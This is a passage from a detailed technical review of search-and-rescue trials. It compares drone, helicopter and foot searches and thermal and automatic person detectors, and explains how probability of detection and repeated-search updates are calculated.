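Nilsen and colleagues found practically no consistent differences between crews, although twelve crews are too few for a firm answer. Scores may also have varied because of the weather on the day and where the volunteers were hiding. The staff guaranteed new hiding places only to returning crews, so different crews may have searched for volunteers in the same places, and one well-hidden volunteer could have lowered several crews' scores. The averages imply 69 finds in 95 opportunities in the spruce.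 If all 95 were independent, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate would be roughly 62% to 81%, but the true interval is probably wider.

#### What the percentages depend on

The POD figures apply to sectors of a particular size, searched for as long as these crews chose. The researchers recorded every flight path but published no sweep widths or coverage, so a planner cannot apply the figures directly to a larger segment. By the random search formula, a POD of 73% corresponds to a coverage of 1.3. If a crew spread the same flying over three times as much spruce forest, coverage would fall to 0.44 and POD to about 35%.

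The weather favoured thermal cameras. At 9 to 15 °C the volunteers stood out clearly from the ground, except on the last day, when sun-warmed rocks in the open sector made people harder to pick out. All flights were in daylight. Nilsen and colleagues warn that results could change considerably on a warm summer day. They also note that Norwegian pine forest is fairly transparent to thermal cameras, so results may differ under other kinds of canopy.

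The crews may also have tried harder than usual. The organisers told them not to treat the exercise as a competition, but Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge that wanting to do well may have raised the POD. Every sector always contained volunteers, and the paper gives no count of false alarms. The paper declares that three of the researchers have leading roles in the police drone unit and a fourth is an instructor in the police helicopter unit.

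Helicopter crews found their third volunteer about 13 minutes sooner than drone teams and their fourth about 17 minutes sooner, after allowing for vegetation and search method. Crews of either kind that began with a quick look from high up found their third volunteer about 10 minutes sooner than those that went straight to a detailed pattern. Because the crews followed their own procedures, it isn't fully clear from the trial why some were faster. Helicopter crews began with a quick look more often, and strong winds on the first two days roughly halved the drones' flight time per battery.

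#### The team with detection software

One of the six drone teams had an extra operator who ran person-detection software on the video. Nilsen and colleagues did not analyse this team separately because it was the only one using the software. Its sorties (at least three) appear to be included in the drone averages. The trial can therefore serve as a baseline for evaluating detection software, but it does not measure the software's effect.

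Measuring that would take a larger trial. If software raised the POD in dense spruce from 73% to 83%, a trial would need about 265 independent detection opportunities with the software and as many without it to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. SAVIOUR had 95 in that forest. Having the same crews search for the same volunteers with and without the software would reduce the number needed, provided the crews could not remember where the volunteers were.

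### Drones compared with searchers on foot

A rescue service also needs to know whether a drone team does better than searchers on the ground. In *Drone Efficacy Study*, Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues (2018) tested this in Ireland and Wales over four days in June and July 2018. They randomly assigned rescuers to 13 teams of four, eight with a drone and five without, to spread experience, fitness and local knowledge evenly.

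The target was a full-length water rescue suit, yellow above the waist and black below, placed where a hiker might have fallen or stopped, such as the foot of a cliff. Each search ended when the team found the suit or after 60 minutes. Teams with a drone found it in 23 of 30 searches (77%), and teams without one in 17 of 20 (85%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 points in the drone's favour to 29 points against it. If these were the true rates, a trial would need about 350 searches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

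In 19 paired searches, the drone teams were faster by an average of 191 seconds. Eyerman and colleagues describe this as the time saved when a drone team finds the victim. But only 17 of the searches without a drone succeeded, so the 19 pairs must either use some searches twice or include failures. Averaging only successful searches also makes a team that misses the hard targets look faster, because its slowest searches are left out. The researchers say the results varied too much to generalise.

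DJI, the drone manufacturer, ran the study with the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), a non-governmental organisation in Brussels, and Black Channel, an Irish research firm. One of the report's four authors is a DJI contributor, DJI and EENA published it, and five of the six aircraft models that the teams flew were DJI's. DJI's involvement did not keep the success rates, the main result unfavourable to drones, out of the report. The executive summary leaves them out, though it gives the three minutes.

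The conditions were also poor for drones. None of the teams brought a thermal camera, because it would have shown too many other hot objects in the warm weather. Participants said that the black and yellow suit was hard to see in full sun, that the drone teams had many false alarms, and that each team had made up its own way of searching. Steve Rhode, chief pilot of a North Carolina fire department, found this familiar. He wrote in *Drone search-and-rescue study reveals potential, limits*, an article for the pilots' association AOPA, that most of the search missions he had flown had a limited chance of success, and that the missing person was never in an open field in bright clothing.

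SAVIOUR's drone teams found 86% of their targets and the 2018 teams found 77%, but the trials were too different to show whether crews had improved. One used thermal cameras to search for living people in cool weather, and the other used colour cameras to search for an unheated suit in sunshine.

### How temperature and height change detection

Each pixel of a thermal camera averages the temperature of everything it covers, so a person stands out less from the background as the drone climbs. Two small trials measured how contrast and height together affect detection.

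For *Requirements and Limitations of Thermal Drones for Effective Search and Rescue* (2019), Burke, McWhirter and colleagues worked with the rescue team at Morecambe Bay, a large expanse of tidal sand and mud in north-west England. On 29 September 2018, seven volunteers took up positions from the team's past incidents. One stood in water up to the shoulders, one lay in long marsh grass and one lay between the rocks of a sea wall. Another hid in a gully, one hid at the edge of a small wood, and two hid together under full canopy in the middle of the wood. The pilot and the people who examined the video knew the general area but not the exact positions.

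They saw all seven, although people were harder to spot in the woodland. Burke and colleagues admit that knowing somebody was there may have helped them spot the people in the wood. Seven finds out of seven are also compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%, so the trial does not give a useful POD.

Its temperature measurements are more informative. From 50 m, the volunteers in the water, the grass and the sea wall appeared 8 to 9 °C warmer than their surroundings. From 100 m, the volunteer in the sea wall appeared only 5.4 °C warmer, because each pixel covered more of the cold rock around the body. The volunteers in and beside the wood appeared about 5 °C warmer even from 50 m, because the pixels covering them also covered leaves and branches.

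Burke and colleagues then simulated a person seen from directly above. They calculated that a person 10 °C warmer than the ground would be detectable as a five-pixel spot from heights of up to 397 m, but one 3 °C warmer only up to 119 m. For a ten-pixel spot, which they consider the minimum for telling a person from an animal, the limits were 199 m and 60 m. If the ground temperature varied by 3 °C instead of 2 °C, an automatic temperature threshold could not pick out the cooler person at any height.

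The 397 m limit looks too high. With the lens and sensor that Burke and colleagues describe, one pixel at that height covers about half a metre, so a person seen from above would fill roughly one pixel, which they say is too few. The effect of contrast is more credible than the exact heights. Losing 7 °C of contrast cut the permitted height by more than two thirds.

Contrast may be even lower at sea on a warm night. *Low Contrast Challenge and Limitations of Thermal Drones* (2024) describes a trial off the Croatian coast near Split, with waves of 1.25 to 2.5 m and the sea at 20.7 °C. Two volunteers floated at a known position, one in a swimsuit and one in a ship's survival suit, while a drone photographed them from heights of 20 to 120 m.

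The swimmer's skin was 22.5 °C, only 1.8 °C warmer than the sea. The swimmer filled 33 bright pixels from 20 m and 3 from 110 m, and was invisible above that. The person in the survival suit was easier to see, although the suit keeps heat in. The suit's surface was cooler than the water and the exposed face was 29 °C, so the camera showed a bright spot with a dark outline. That person filled 4 pixels at 120 m. An observer could identify the person from up to 60 m and recognise a human being from up to 80 m. Above 80 m, the observer could see only that something was there.

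A picture from 120 m covers 36 times as much sea as one from 20 m, but the observers in Croatia knew where to look. A tired operator scanning the whole of a moving picture might easily miss the three pixels they found. The trial shows how high a drone can fly before a person disappears from the image, but a crew would probably have to fly lower to notice somebody reliably.

The four trials cover very different situations:

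| Trial | Targets | Conditions | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIOUR 2024, Norway | 45 motionless volunteers, 251 detection opportunities | Daylight, 9 to 15 °C, three densities of vegetation | POD 83% for helicopters and 86% for drones; 71% and 73% in dense spruce | Night, warm weather, moving people, the effect of software |
| Ireland and Wales, 2018 | A rescue suit, 50 searches | Dry, sunny hills, cliffs and grassland | Found in 77% of searches with a drone, 85% without | Thermal cameras, living people |
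| Morecambe Bay, 2018 | 7 volunteers | Cool day, thermal camera at 50 to 100 m | All seen; too few for a useful POD | Night, searches of empty ground |
| Croatian coast | 2 volunteers at a known position | Warm sea at night, thermal camera at 20 to 120 m | Visible up to 110 m (swimsuit) and at 120 m (survival suit); no POD | Cold sea, people at unknown positions |

None of the trials tested a crew searching at night for someone who had been lying still under trees for hours in cold, wet clothes. A planner has to extrapolate to that kind of search, and SAVIOUR's 73% is more likely to be too high for it than too low.

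### How well searchers judge their own POD

Without measured values, planners often ask searchers to estimate the probability of detection (POD) when they return. This is difficult because searchers must judge how likely they were to see something they did not see, in an area they may not have covered completely.

Koester and colleagues compared such estimates with measured results in their experiments on foot. According to training slides from the Mountaineer Area Rescue Group (2012) that summarise the experiments, the searchers' predictions for high- and medium-visibility targets were significantly inaccurate 78% of the time, judged against a band of 10% either side of a perfect prediction.

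Some of that error must come from chance in the measurement. If a searcher passes ten dummies with a true POD of 50%, they will find four, five or six about two thirds of the time. Even a searcher who knew the true POD exactly would therefore be more than 10 points out in about a third of such tests. But 78% is far above a third, so most of the error probably comes from the searchers' judgement.

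The slides include an example of how a planner can check an estimate. Five searchers, 5 m apart, report a POD of 40% for a segment of about 0.35 km². Their satellite tracks show that each walked 2.7 km, or 13.4 km in all. The slides take the sweep width to be the average maximum detection range, 30 feet (9.1 m):

C = 9.1 m × 13,400 m ÷ 346,000 m² = 0.35

The random formula then gives a POD of 30%. The searchers had looked very thoroughly at a fifth of the segment and hardly at all at the rest, and such uneven coverage is hard to turn into one number from memory.

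Whether the searchers' 40% estimate was wrong depends on the sweep width. The slides call the detection range a conservative substitute for sweep width, and Chiacchia and colleagues later found that sweep width was about 1.1 to 1.8 times a similar distance. Those factors would put the POD between 32% and 47%, which would make 40% a reasonable guess. The tracks show where the team went, but the planner still needs a sweep width from a trial.

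Experienced planners also find probabilities hard to judge. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, gave 32 people trained in search planning the same fictional case of a lost hunter and asked how likely it was that the hunter had left the search area. Those who then considered five specific ways out raised their average estimate from 19% to 22%, while those who considered five segments inside the area lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The shifts were small and the experiment concerned probability of area, not POD, but it shows that the wording of a question can change an expert's estimate.

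After each SAVIOUR sortie, the crew recorded an estimate of its own POD, but Nilsen and colleagues do not report those estimates or compare them with the measured values. A sortie with five volunteers can only score 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so comparing one estimate with one result shows little about a crew's accuracy. Grouping sorties with similar estimates would work better. If the crews that estimated about 80% found about 80% of their volunteers overall, planners could give some weight to such estimates in similar conditions.

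## What trials of automatic detectors found

SAVIOUR had only one drone team with detection software, too few to measure what the software added. Trials of the detectors themselves test whether the recall that developers measure beforehand predicts how many people a flight will find. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Validation of UAV Search and Detection System in Real Wilderness Environment*, did so on Učka, a mountain in Croatia.

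### Recall on Učka in July and October

On 7 July 2024 the researchers, from the University of Rijeka, flew two drones by hand over 28 volunteers at many heights. Three annotators marked the people in the photographs and two other reviewers checked the marks. The team cut the photographs into tiles and used them to train YOLOv8, a detection network already trained to recognise people in everyday pictures. They measured its recall for each band of ground sampling distance. Recall was at least 0.95 up to 2.5 cm per pixel. It fell to 0.62 between 5.5 and 6 cm, and to 0.14 beyond that.

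On 27 October the team returned with 78 volunteers. To spread people evenly without assigning positions, they set up a treasure hunt, with 50 markers in each of three zones that together cover 1.5 km². In each zone, 25 to 27 volunteers looked for the markers. A drone then flew itself over the zones. Its control program keeps a map of the chance that somebody is still undetected at each spot, steers toward the places where most of that chance remains, and adjusts height and speed to the slope. The team made five flights, grouped into three missions.

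Recall in October was lower than in July in every band except the finest:

| Ground sampling distance (cm per pixel) | July | October, mission 1 | October, mission 2 | October, mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 | – | – |

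Fog that was not in the forecast spoiled the images from missions 2 and 3. Mission 3 also had only seven marked people, too few for reliable figures. Recall per flight ranged from 0.16 to 0.74. The lowest recall came from a flight with a zoom camera, whose images were so poor that even the annotators could hardly find anyone.

The July figures were probably too high, because the test pictures came from the same day and place as the training pictures, and most of the 28 volunteers had kept to one path. Venkat and Anjali measured the effect of such overlap on a public collection of thermal drone pictures. Their small detector found 32.7% of the people when pictures from the same recordings appeared in both the training and test sets, and 12.3% when they kept each recording in only one set. Other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap.

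Training on local pictures still helped. Across the October flights, the network with the July training had a recall of 0.65, against 0.46 for the same network off the shelf. Its precision, the share of its boxes that contain a person, was 0.74 against 0.33. In the fog of mission 2, the off-the-shelf network found more people, with a recall of 0.71 against 0.51 at 1.5 to 2 cm per pixel, but three quarters of its boxes were false alarms. All these precision figures come from photographs with at least one person in them, so a planner can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect over empty ground.

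### From recall to a predicted curve

Dumenčić and colleagues used the July recall to predict what share of the people a flight would find as it went along. The calculation has three steps. For each spot on the ground, the program adds up recall over the time that the camera has the spot in view, using the value for the drone's distance at each moment. Call the total c. The chance of detecting somebody at that spot is then

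POD = 1 − e^−c

Finally, the program multiplies each spot's POD by its probability of area and adds up the results. This applies the random search formula to each spot, with c in place of coverage. The researchers also call c "coverage", but it measures time in view and doesn't use sweep width.

The formula treats every moment in view as an independent chance, which successive photographs of the same volunteer are not.

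It also means that the predicted POD changes little when recall changes. At the planned height of 55 m, the main camera covers about 70 by 39 m of level ground, so a drone at its top speed of 10 m/s keeps each spot in view for about four seconds. If the program counts time in seconds, July's recall of 0.953 gives c = 3.8 and a POD of 98%, and October's 0.68 gives c = 2.7 and a POD of 93%. The software's miss rate per picture rose from 5% to 32%, but the predicted POD fell by only five points.

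The ground covered matters much more. In the 1,400 seconds of the first flight, the drone could have flown at most 14 km and photographed about 0.98 km², two thirds of the three zones. On these assumptions, the predicted share of people found could not exceed 63% with July's recall or 60% with October's. The predicted curve therefore depends mainly on where the drone had flown, so a close match with the actual finds would be weak evidence about the detector.

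### Why a correlation of 0.99 proves little

To compare the prediction with the finds, the researchers had to tell volunteers apart and establish when each first appeared in a photograph. They relied mainly on jacket colours, but some volunteers had not written theirs down and others had taken their jackets off. On the second, third and fourth flights, greater height, a poor camera or fog made individuals unrecognisable. The fifth flight had too few people, which left only the first flight for the comparison.

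For that flight, Dumenčić and colleagues plotted the predicted share found, the share identified by annotators and the share detected by the software. The software's curve had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the predicted curve, and two rank correlations were both 1. They concluded that "the search and motion control systems are validated."

But running totals of people found and of predicted finds can only rise, and two series that rise at every step always have a rank correlation of 1. The Pearson correlation ignores scale, so if the prediction climbs in ten equal steps to 60% while the finds climb in ten equal steps to 30%, the correlation is 1 even though the prediction is twice too high. The very small p-values (about 10^−21 for the Pearson test) don't show that the prediction is accurate either, because they assume independent data points, and each running total contains all the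 earlier ones.

A planner needs to know whether the predicted level is right, but the researchers give no number for the gap between the curves. They could have tested the prediction by counting the people each flight found. If the formula predicts that a flight will find half of 78 volunteers, the expected count is 39, and chance alone would produce anything from about 30 to 48. A count of 20 would have refuted the prediction, but one flight could not have distinguished a true rate of 50% from one of 45%.

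The experiment came close to allowing such a count, since the organisers knew how many people they had sent into the zones, but they did not know where each one was. Some volunteers strayed outside their zones because their phones had no signal. The ground truth therefore came from annotators who examined the photographs, and a volunteer whom nobody could see in any photograph counted as neither found nor missed. Most of the photographs with people in them came from around the hilltop take-off point, where two operators stood throughout and many volunteers dropped in. The measured recall may therefore be a poor guide to how well the detector finds somebody lying in scrub.

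### Airborne optical sectioning

Učka has mostly low vegetation. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2020) tested combining many thermal pictures before looking for people in dense forest, where SAVIOUR's crews did worst.

The drone flew back and forth over a 30 m by 30 m square of forest at a height of 30 to 35 m. It took a picture every metre, about 360 in ten minutes. Each picture showed different parts of the forest floor through gaps in the leaves. A computer calculated the camera's exact position for every picture, shifted the pictures so that points on the ground lined up, and averaged them.

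A person on the ground is in the same place in all the shifted pictures, so their warmth adds up. A leaf is closer to the camera, so it appears in a different place in each one. With the drone at 35 m, the patch of ground behind a leaf 20 m up moves 1.3 m backwards for every metre the drone flies forward. Over a 30 m line, the leaf smears across 40 m of ground and nearly disappears.

Averaging also weakens the person's signal. If someone 8 °C warmer than the surroundings is visible through the leaves in a quarter of the pictures, the difference in the averaged picture is about 2 °C. The software therefore increases the contrast before searching. The shape of a body remains clear enough after this processing that Schedl and colleagues could train their detector on people lying in an open meadow.

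The test pictures came from eight flights over people lying in the woods and two over empty forest. Annotators marked 57 people in the combined pictures. The detector found 53 of them (93%) and raised two false alarms, one of them for a dog. It found all 23 people in conifer forest, 21 of 22 in broadleaf forest and 9 of 12 in mixed forest. A detector run on the individual pictures found half the people visible in them and raised three false alarms for every person it found.

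The advantage over single pictures is too large to be due to chance, but 93% is probably a little high. The researchers tried four combinations of contrast settings, which found 33, 44, 48 and 53 people, and reported the best as their main result. Two of the flights covered the same spot on the same day with ten people each, so the 57 people are not all independent cases. Even if they were, the exact 95% interval would run from 83% to 98%. All the flights over people in the forest were in October and November, when cool ground makes a warm body easier to see.

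The group published a second set of trials in 2021, which Venkat and Anjali summarise. This time a small computer on the drone combined the pictures, ran the detector and adapted the route during the flight. In 17 field experiments the system found 38 of 42 hidden people. The interval for that detection rate is 77% to 97%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 23%. On paths set in advance, the system raised one false alert.

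The method is slow. The drone flew at about 1 m/s and took eight flights to search about 6 hectares. The spruce sector at SAVIOUR, where drone crews found 73% of the volunteers, covers 11 hectares and would take about 15 flights at that rate. The Austrian figure of 90% may reflect a better method, easier forest, or both, and only a trial of both systems over the same volunteers could show which. The method also requires that people keep still while the drone takes its pictures, that their bodies are warmer than the ground, and that the camera's position is known precisely for every picture. The 2021 trials did not cover warm weather or flights at 100 m and above.

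Venkat and Anjali regard the method's result as the strongest for people under a canopy, and propose using the method as a second step. Under their plan, which has not yet been carried out, a fast colour flight would flag promising areas and a slow thermal flight would then look under the trees. Oliver Bimber, one of the method's inventors, also worked on the Weitefeld photographs, single colour pictures taken from about 300 m. Volunteers had marked fewer than 3.5% of the objects that automatic methods flagged in those pictures, and a detector trained on the marked objects failed too.

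### Software and human reviewers on the same pictures

In searches by Croatia's mountain rescue service, a drone takes about 300 photographs per flight, and a day's search can produce more than 2,000. *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) reports that a reviewer needs 5 to 45 seconds for each photograph, so one person would need about 3 to 25 hours to review 2,000. Software needs less than a second per photograph.

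Gotovac and colleagues staged search missions in Croatian karst, a landscape of pale rock, bushes and sinkholes, full of person-sized shapes and shadows. They chose clothes, postures and hiding places from records of real searches, and gave each pretend victim a satellite locator so that they knew the true positions. The drone flew at 50 m. Experts from the rescue service then used a web application to examine the photographs, some raw and some with the software's boxes already drawn.

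The software had a higher recall than an expert, and experts were more accurate when they worked on pictures it had already marked. The test favoured the software, because the researchers had developed it themselves and trained it on HERIDAL, a collection they had built from the same kind of terrain. Gotovac and colleagues acknowledge that an expert in an unfamiliar landscape may notice a person or a rucksack that the software has never learned to recognise.

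A single expert is also a low standard for comparison. If each reviewer finds 60% of the people, two reviewers working independently find 84% between them. A rescue service that can send its pictures to volunteers at home, as the Croatian one does, can raise recall by adding reviewers as well as by using software.

Whether the software saves time depends on how many false alarms it raises. On HERIDAL, one of the group's detectors had a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 34.8%, and another had 85.0% and 58.1%. The test portion has 337 people in 101 pictures, so the detectors raised about 5.6 and 2.0 false alarms per picture. At those rates, a day's 2,000 pictures would produce roughly 11,000 or 4,100 false alarms. The analyst at Cergowa cleared hits at about four seconds each, and at that pace the review would take 13 hours or 5. The detector with four points more recall would therefore take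 the team eight more hours, and looking at every picture without software might be quicker.

Software can also do some of this sifting. Venkat and Anjali had a standard detector pick the 16 most person-like spots in each picture and sent only those cut-outs to a second network on the ground, which scored them again. Recall at unfamiliar locations rose from 44.9% to 53.7% (95% interval for the gain, 2.4 to 12.5 points). False alarms fell on average to 0.64 per picture, but the drop was within the range of chance. At two pictures a second, one drone would still produce 77 false alarms a minute, although many may be repeat detections of the same rock.

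Sending only 16 cut-outs also causes misses. The person was among all the detector's boxes 81% of the time, but among the best 16 only 71% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the cut-outs cannot find the person in the other 29% of cases.

### ViDAR and the search for people at sea

Detection is simpler over open water than over karst, because almost anything that stands out from the waves is worth checking. ViDAR, a camera system for aircraft, scans for objects on the sea surface and alerts the crew to them. Its suppliers report a detection rate of 96% to 98% and a sweep width of 3.2 nautical miles, compared with 0.1 for the unaided eye.

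If those numbers hold, an aircraft using ViDAR can search a square of 10 by 10 nautical miles at a coverage of 1 by flying 31 nautical miles of track, while one relying on an observer with a sweep width of 0.1 nautical miles needs 1,000. By the random search formula, both searches have a POD of 63%. But if ViDAR's true sweep width that day were a third of the advertised one, the 31 miles would give a coverage of 0.33 and a POD of 28%. The crew would have finished the square in less than an hour and would probably move on.

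A detection rate alone is even less useful to a planner, because it depends on how far from the track the testers stopped counting misses, as the Coast Guard's helicopter trials showed. Sea state matters at least as much. Rough weather cut the sweep width of Coast Guard boat crews by more than 90%. Whitecaps should also make detection harder for a camera that looks for bright shapes on dark water, so a single sweep width cannot describe ViDAR in all weather.

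In their 2023 work on drone sweep widths, Sulaiman and Pierce could cite only the manufacturer's figures for the ViDAR detector. A coast guard could check those figures with anchored targets, as the U.S. Coast Guard tested its crews from 1978, but it would also have to record false alarms. Until a coast guard publishes such a trial, planners should treat the manufacturer's figure of 3.2 nautical miles as a best case.

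### The DARPA Triage Challenge and vision-language models

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run the largest recent contest for robots that look for injured people, the Triage Challenge. Teams must find the victims of a mock mass-casualty incident and assess their injuries from a distance, without a medic on the spot, according to *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025), which describes one team's drones and ground robots. The University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the challenge and $1.5 million with drones and the four-legged robot Spot (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

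Teams earn points for medical findings, so a winning score can't be converted into a detection rate. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) sets out the scoring for field tests with 20 casualties. A correct report on severe bleeding earns four points within the "golden" time window, when treatment is most likely to save the person, and two points after it. Teams earn nothing for a wrong report or for a casualty the robots never found, so a team that found every casualty but diagnosed them poorly could score the same as a team that missed half the casualties and judged the others well.

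The organisers know how many casualties there are, so they could publish recall separately. Even a perfect result would be only modest evidence, because finding 20 out of 20 casualties is consistent with a miss rate of up to 14% (95% upper bound), and the recall figure would combine drones and ground robots.

Several newer systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and can answer in words, so an operator can ask for "a person trapped in the warehouse" instead of setting a threshold. Tests so far have mostly looked at how these systems work with people or in simulation. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants did a drone triage task with and without an AI assistant. They rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with the assistant, and also rated their trust in it. The ratings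 don't measure whether participants overlooked more or fewer casualties. High trust may be a warning sign, because the students in the flight simulator missed many events when their computer aid stayed silent.

In *HEROIC*, Chauhan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured success at finding people, but in a simulator. One drone and one legged robot had 15 minutes to find a target and stay close to it for ten seconds. They succeeded in 84% of runs across six kinds of scene. Other search methods using the same detector succeeded in 35% to 54%.

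Chauhan and colleagues checked 64,000 of their detector's outputs against the simulator's record. A program meant to filter out false alarms did no better than guessing when a person was less than 20 pixels tall in the image, and it was reliable from 30 pixels. This height is the camera's focal length in pixels times the person's visible height, divided by the distance. With their camera, a standing person reaches 30 pixels at 13.8 m, and a person 55% visible in rubble at 7.6 m. If the drone cannot safely fly that low, it stops searching and guides the ground robot instead.

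The 7.6 m figure applies to an image of 640 by 480 pixels. The main camera on Učka has a focal length about 17 times as long in pixels, so the same rule would allow about 130 m if only pixel count mattered. Dust, shadow and the angle of view also matter in real rubble, and a simulator includes only as much of them as its programmers put in.

In Chauhan and colleagues' system, once a robot has inspected a place and its vision-language model has rejected the sighting, both robots avoid everything within 6 m of that place for the rest of the mission. If the model wrongly rejected a victim, neither robot will return, and the miss could go unnoticed. Places that a robot could not reach remain open to search.

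### Floods, earthquakes and collapsed buildings

Most of the evidence on automatic detection comes from the wilderness. Učka, the forests near Linz and the Croatian karst are countryside, as were the hills where SAVIOUR and the 2018 trial in Ireland and Wales tested human crews. The trials at Morecambe Bay and near Split took place on a tidal shore and at sea. None of these trials put volunteers in a flooded street or a collapsed building. DARPA's mock incidents, which had fog, dust and narrow passages, come closest to those conditions, but their scores combine finding people with diagnosing them.

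Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to fill the gap by simulating disaster conditions in wilderness photographs. They added sun glare on water, muddy water, flooding, smoke, rain and the dust that hangs over collapsed buildings. On the SARD pictures, the three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain. One of them found 39% of the people in the heaviest smoke but only 6% in the heaviest dust, although the two effects reduce a picture's contrast almost equally. A team that has tested its detector in smoke therefore can't assume that it will work after an earthquake.

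Simulated conditions may also leave out what makes real ones difficult. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors on moderately darkened pictures, recall in the darkest simulated pictures rose by 0.06 to 0.19, but the improvement did not carry over to real night photographs. Training on simulated floods may likewise fail to prepare detectors for real ones, and only flights over volunteers in real water could show whether it does.

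Almost anyone a detector finds on an empty mountain is worth checking, but in a disaster area most of the people it finds may not need help. Suppose a drone flies over a flooded district with 200 people outdoors, of whom 5 need rescue. A detector with a recall of 0.9 raises about 180 correct alerts, and only four or five of them are for people in danger. Even if the detector has perfect precision at finding people, about 97% of the reviewer's work goes on people who don't need rescue. The people in the worst trouble may be indoors or under a fallen floor, where an aerial camera has a probability of detection of zero whatever the detector's recall.

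## Repeated searches and the cumulative probability of success

A field trial usually measures one search, but a real operation can last for days and send several teams over the same ground. Most of those searches find nobody. Each unsuccessful search lowers the probability that the missing person is in the searched segment and raises it for every other place, by an amount that depends on the probability of detection (POD) the planner assigns to the search.

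### How an empty search changes the map

Suppose a segment has a probability of area (POA) of 0.60, and a drone searches it with a POD of 0.75. In 100 such operations, the person is in the segment in 60, and the drone finds 45 of those people. It finds nobody in the other 55 operations, because it misses the person in 15 and the person is somewhere else in 40. If the drone finds nobody, the segment's POA therefore falls from 0.60 to 15 ÷ 55, or about 0.27.

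This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

new POA = POA × (1 − POD) ÷ (1 − POA × POD)

The divisor is the chance that the search finds nobody. Dividing the POA of every unsearched place by this number raises the total POA outside the segment from 40% to 73%.

The U.S. Coast Guard document skips the division and simply lowers the segment's POA to 0.15. Both methods rank the segments in the same order, and the undivided numbers are easier to add up later. The example below shows both, for two days of searching:

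| | Segment A | Segment B | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Day 1: search A with POD 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The same, rescaled to 100% | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| Day 2: search B with POD 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| The same, rescaled to 100% | 40% | 27% | 33% |

After the first day B is the likeliest place, although nobody has learned anything about B directly. After the second day A leads again.

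The last column matters because Bayes' rule can never raise a POA of zero. A planner who assumes that the person must be in A or B will keep dividing the probability between them, no matter how many searches fail.

*AeroBelief* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,320 drone searches for a target on the ground, using a sensor that made mistakes at known rates. The control program found and confirmed 84% of the targets when it lowered the probability that the target was in places it had already viewed without a detection. The same program confirmed under 3% when it ignored those empty views, probably because it kept returning to the same place.

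Their update lowers the probability only for ground the drone could see. A spot behind an obstacle keeps its probability, so the map still shows it as unsearched.

### Adding up several searches

If two searches of the same segment are independent, the chance that both miss the person is the product of their separate chances of missing. The Coast Guard document gives the example of one search with a POD of 0.6 and another with a POD of 0.7. Together they miss with a chance of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the cumulative POD is 0.88. For any number of searches,

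cumulative POD = 1 − (1 − POD₁) × (1 − POD₂) × … × (1 − PODₙ)

or, in shorter notation, 1 − ∏(1 − POD).

The cumulative probability of success (POS) is the chance that the searchers have found the person by the end of all searches so far. To calculate it, the planner multiplies each segment's original POA by its cumulative POD and adds up the results:

cumulative POS = Σ (POA × cumulative POD)

In the two-day example, the cumulative probability of success is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.545. As a check, the last row of undivided numbers adds up to 0.455, and 1 − 0.455 = 0.545.

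Adding a rescaled probability to one that hasn't been rescaled gives a wrong total. After day 1, B's rescaled POA is 43%, so the second search has a 22% chance of success. Adding this to the first day's 42% gives 64%, which is too high because the 22% applies only to the 58% of cases in which the first search failed. The second day adds 0.58 × 0.22, or about 0.125.

The formulas also assume that the person does not move. Somebody who walks into segment A after the drone has left has a POD of zero for that flight. For this reason, the Coast Guard document advises against using a cumulative POD in practice. It recommends adjusting the POAs after each search, calculating the POS of the next search from the adjusted figures, and adding up the POS values. A planner can then shift probability between segments from one search to the next, in case the person has moved.

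### Why a second pass finds fewer people than the first

A more serious weakness of the cumulative POD rule is that it gives the second search the same chance of finding someone as the first, although the first has already found the people who were easy to find. Adjusting the POAs does not fix this.

Suppose that in a certain kind of woodland the camera cannot see 20% of people from above, and the software has a 0.875 chance of detecting each of the others on every pass. Out of 1,000 people in such segments, 200 are invisible and 800 are visible. The first pass finds 700 people, so its POD is 0.70. Of the 300 people it misses, 200 are invisible, so the second pass can find only the other 100. It finds about 88 of them, and the third pass finds about 11.

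| Passes | POD by the rule | True POD | Chance that the latest pass finds a person whom the earlier ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 5% |

No number of passes can raise the true POD above 0.80.

If such a segment has a POA of 0.60 and two passes find nobody, a planner who trusts the rule calculates 0.60 × 0.09 = 0.054 for the segment and 0.40 for everywhere else, which gives a new POA of 12%. The true figures are 0.60 × 0.2125 = 0.1275 and 0.40, so the POA should be 24%. The planner therefore thinks the segment is half as likely to hold the person as it really is. After a third pass that also found nobody, the planner's POA would be 4% and the true POA 23%.

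Even this example overstates the software's performance, because it assumes that each pass has an independent chance of detecting a visible person. A second flight along the same lines at the same time of day takes nearly the same pictures, and unchanged software will normally miss the same people in them. If the software missed the same 100 visible people every time, the true POD would stay at 0.70 and the segment's POA at 31%, however many times the drone flew.

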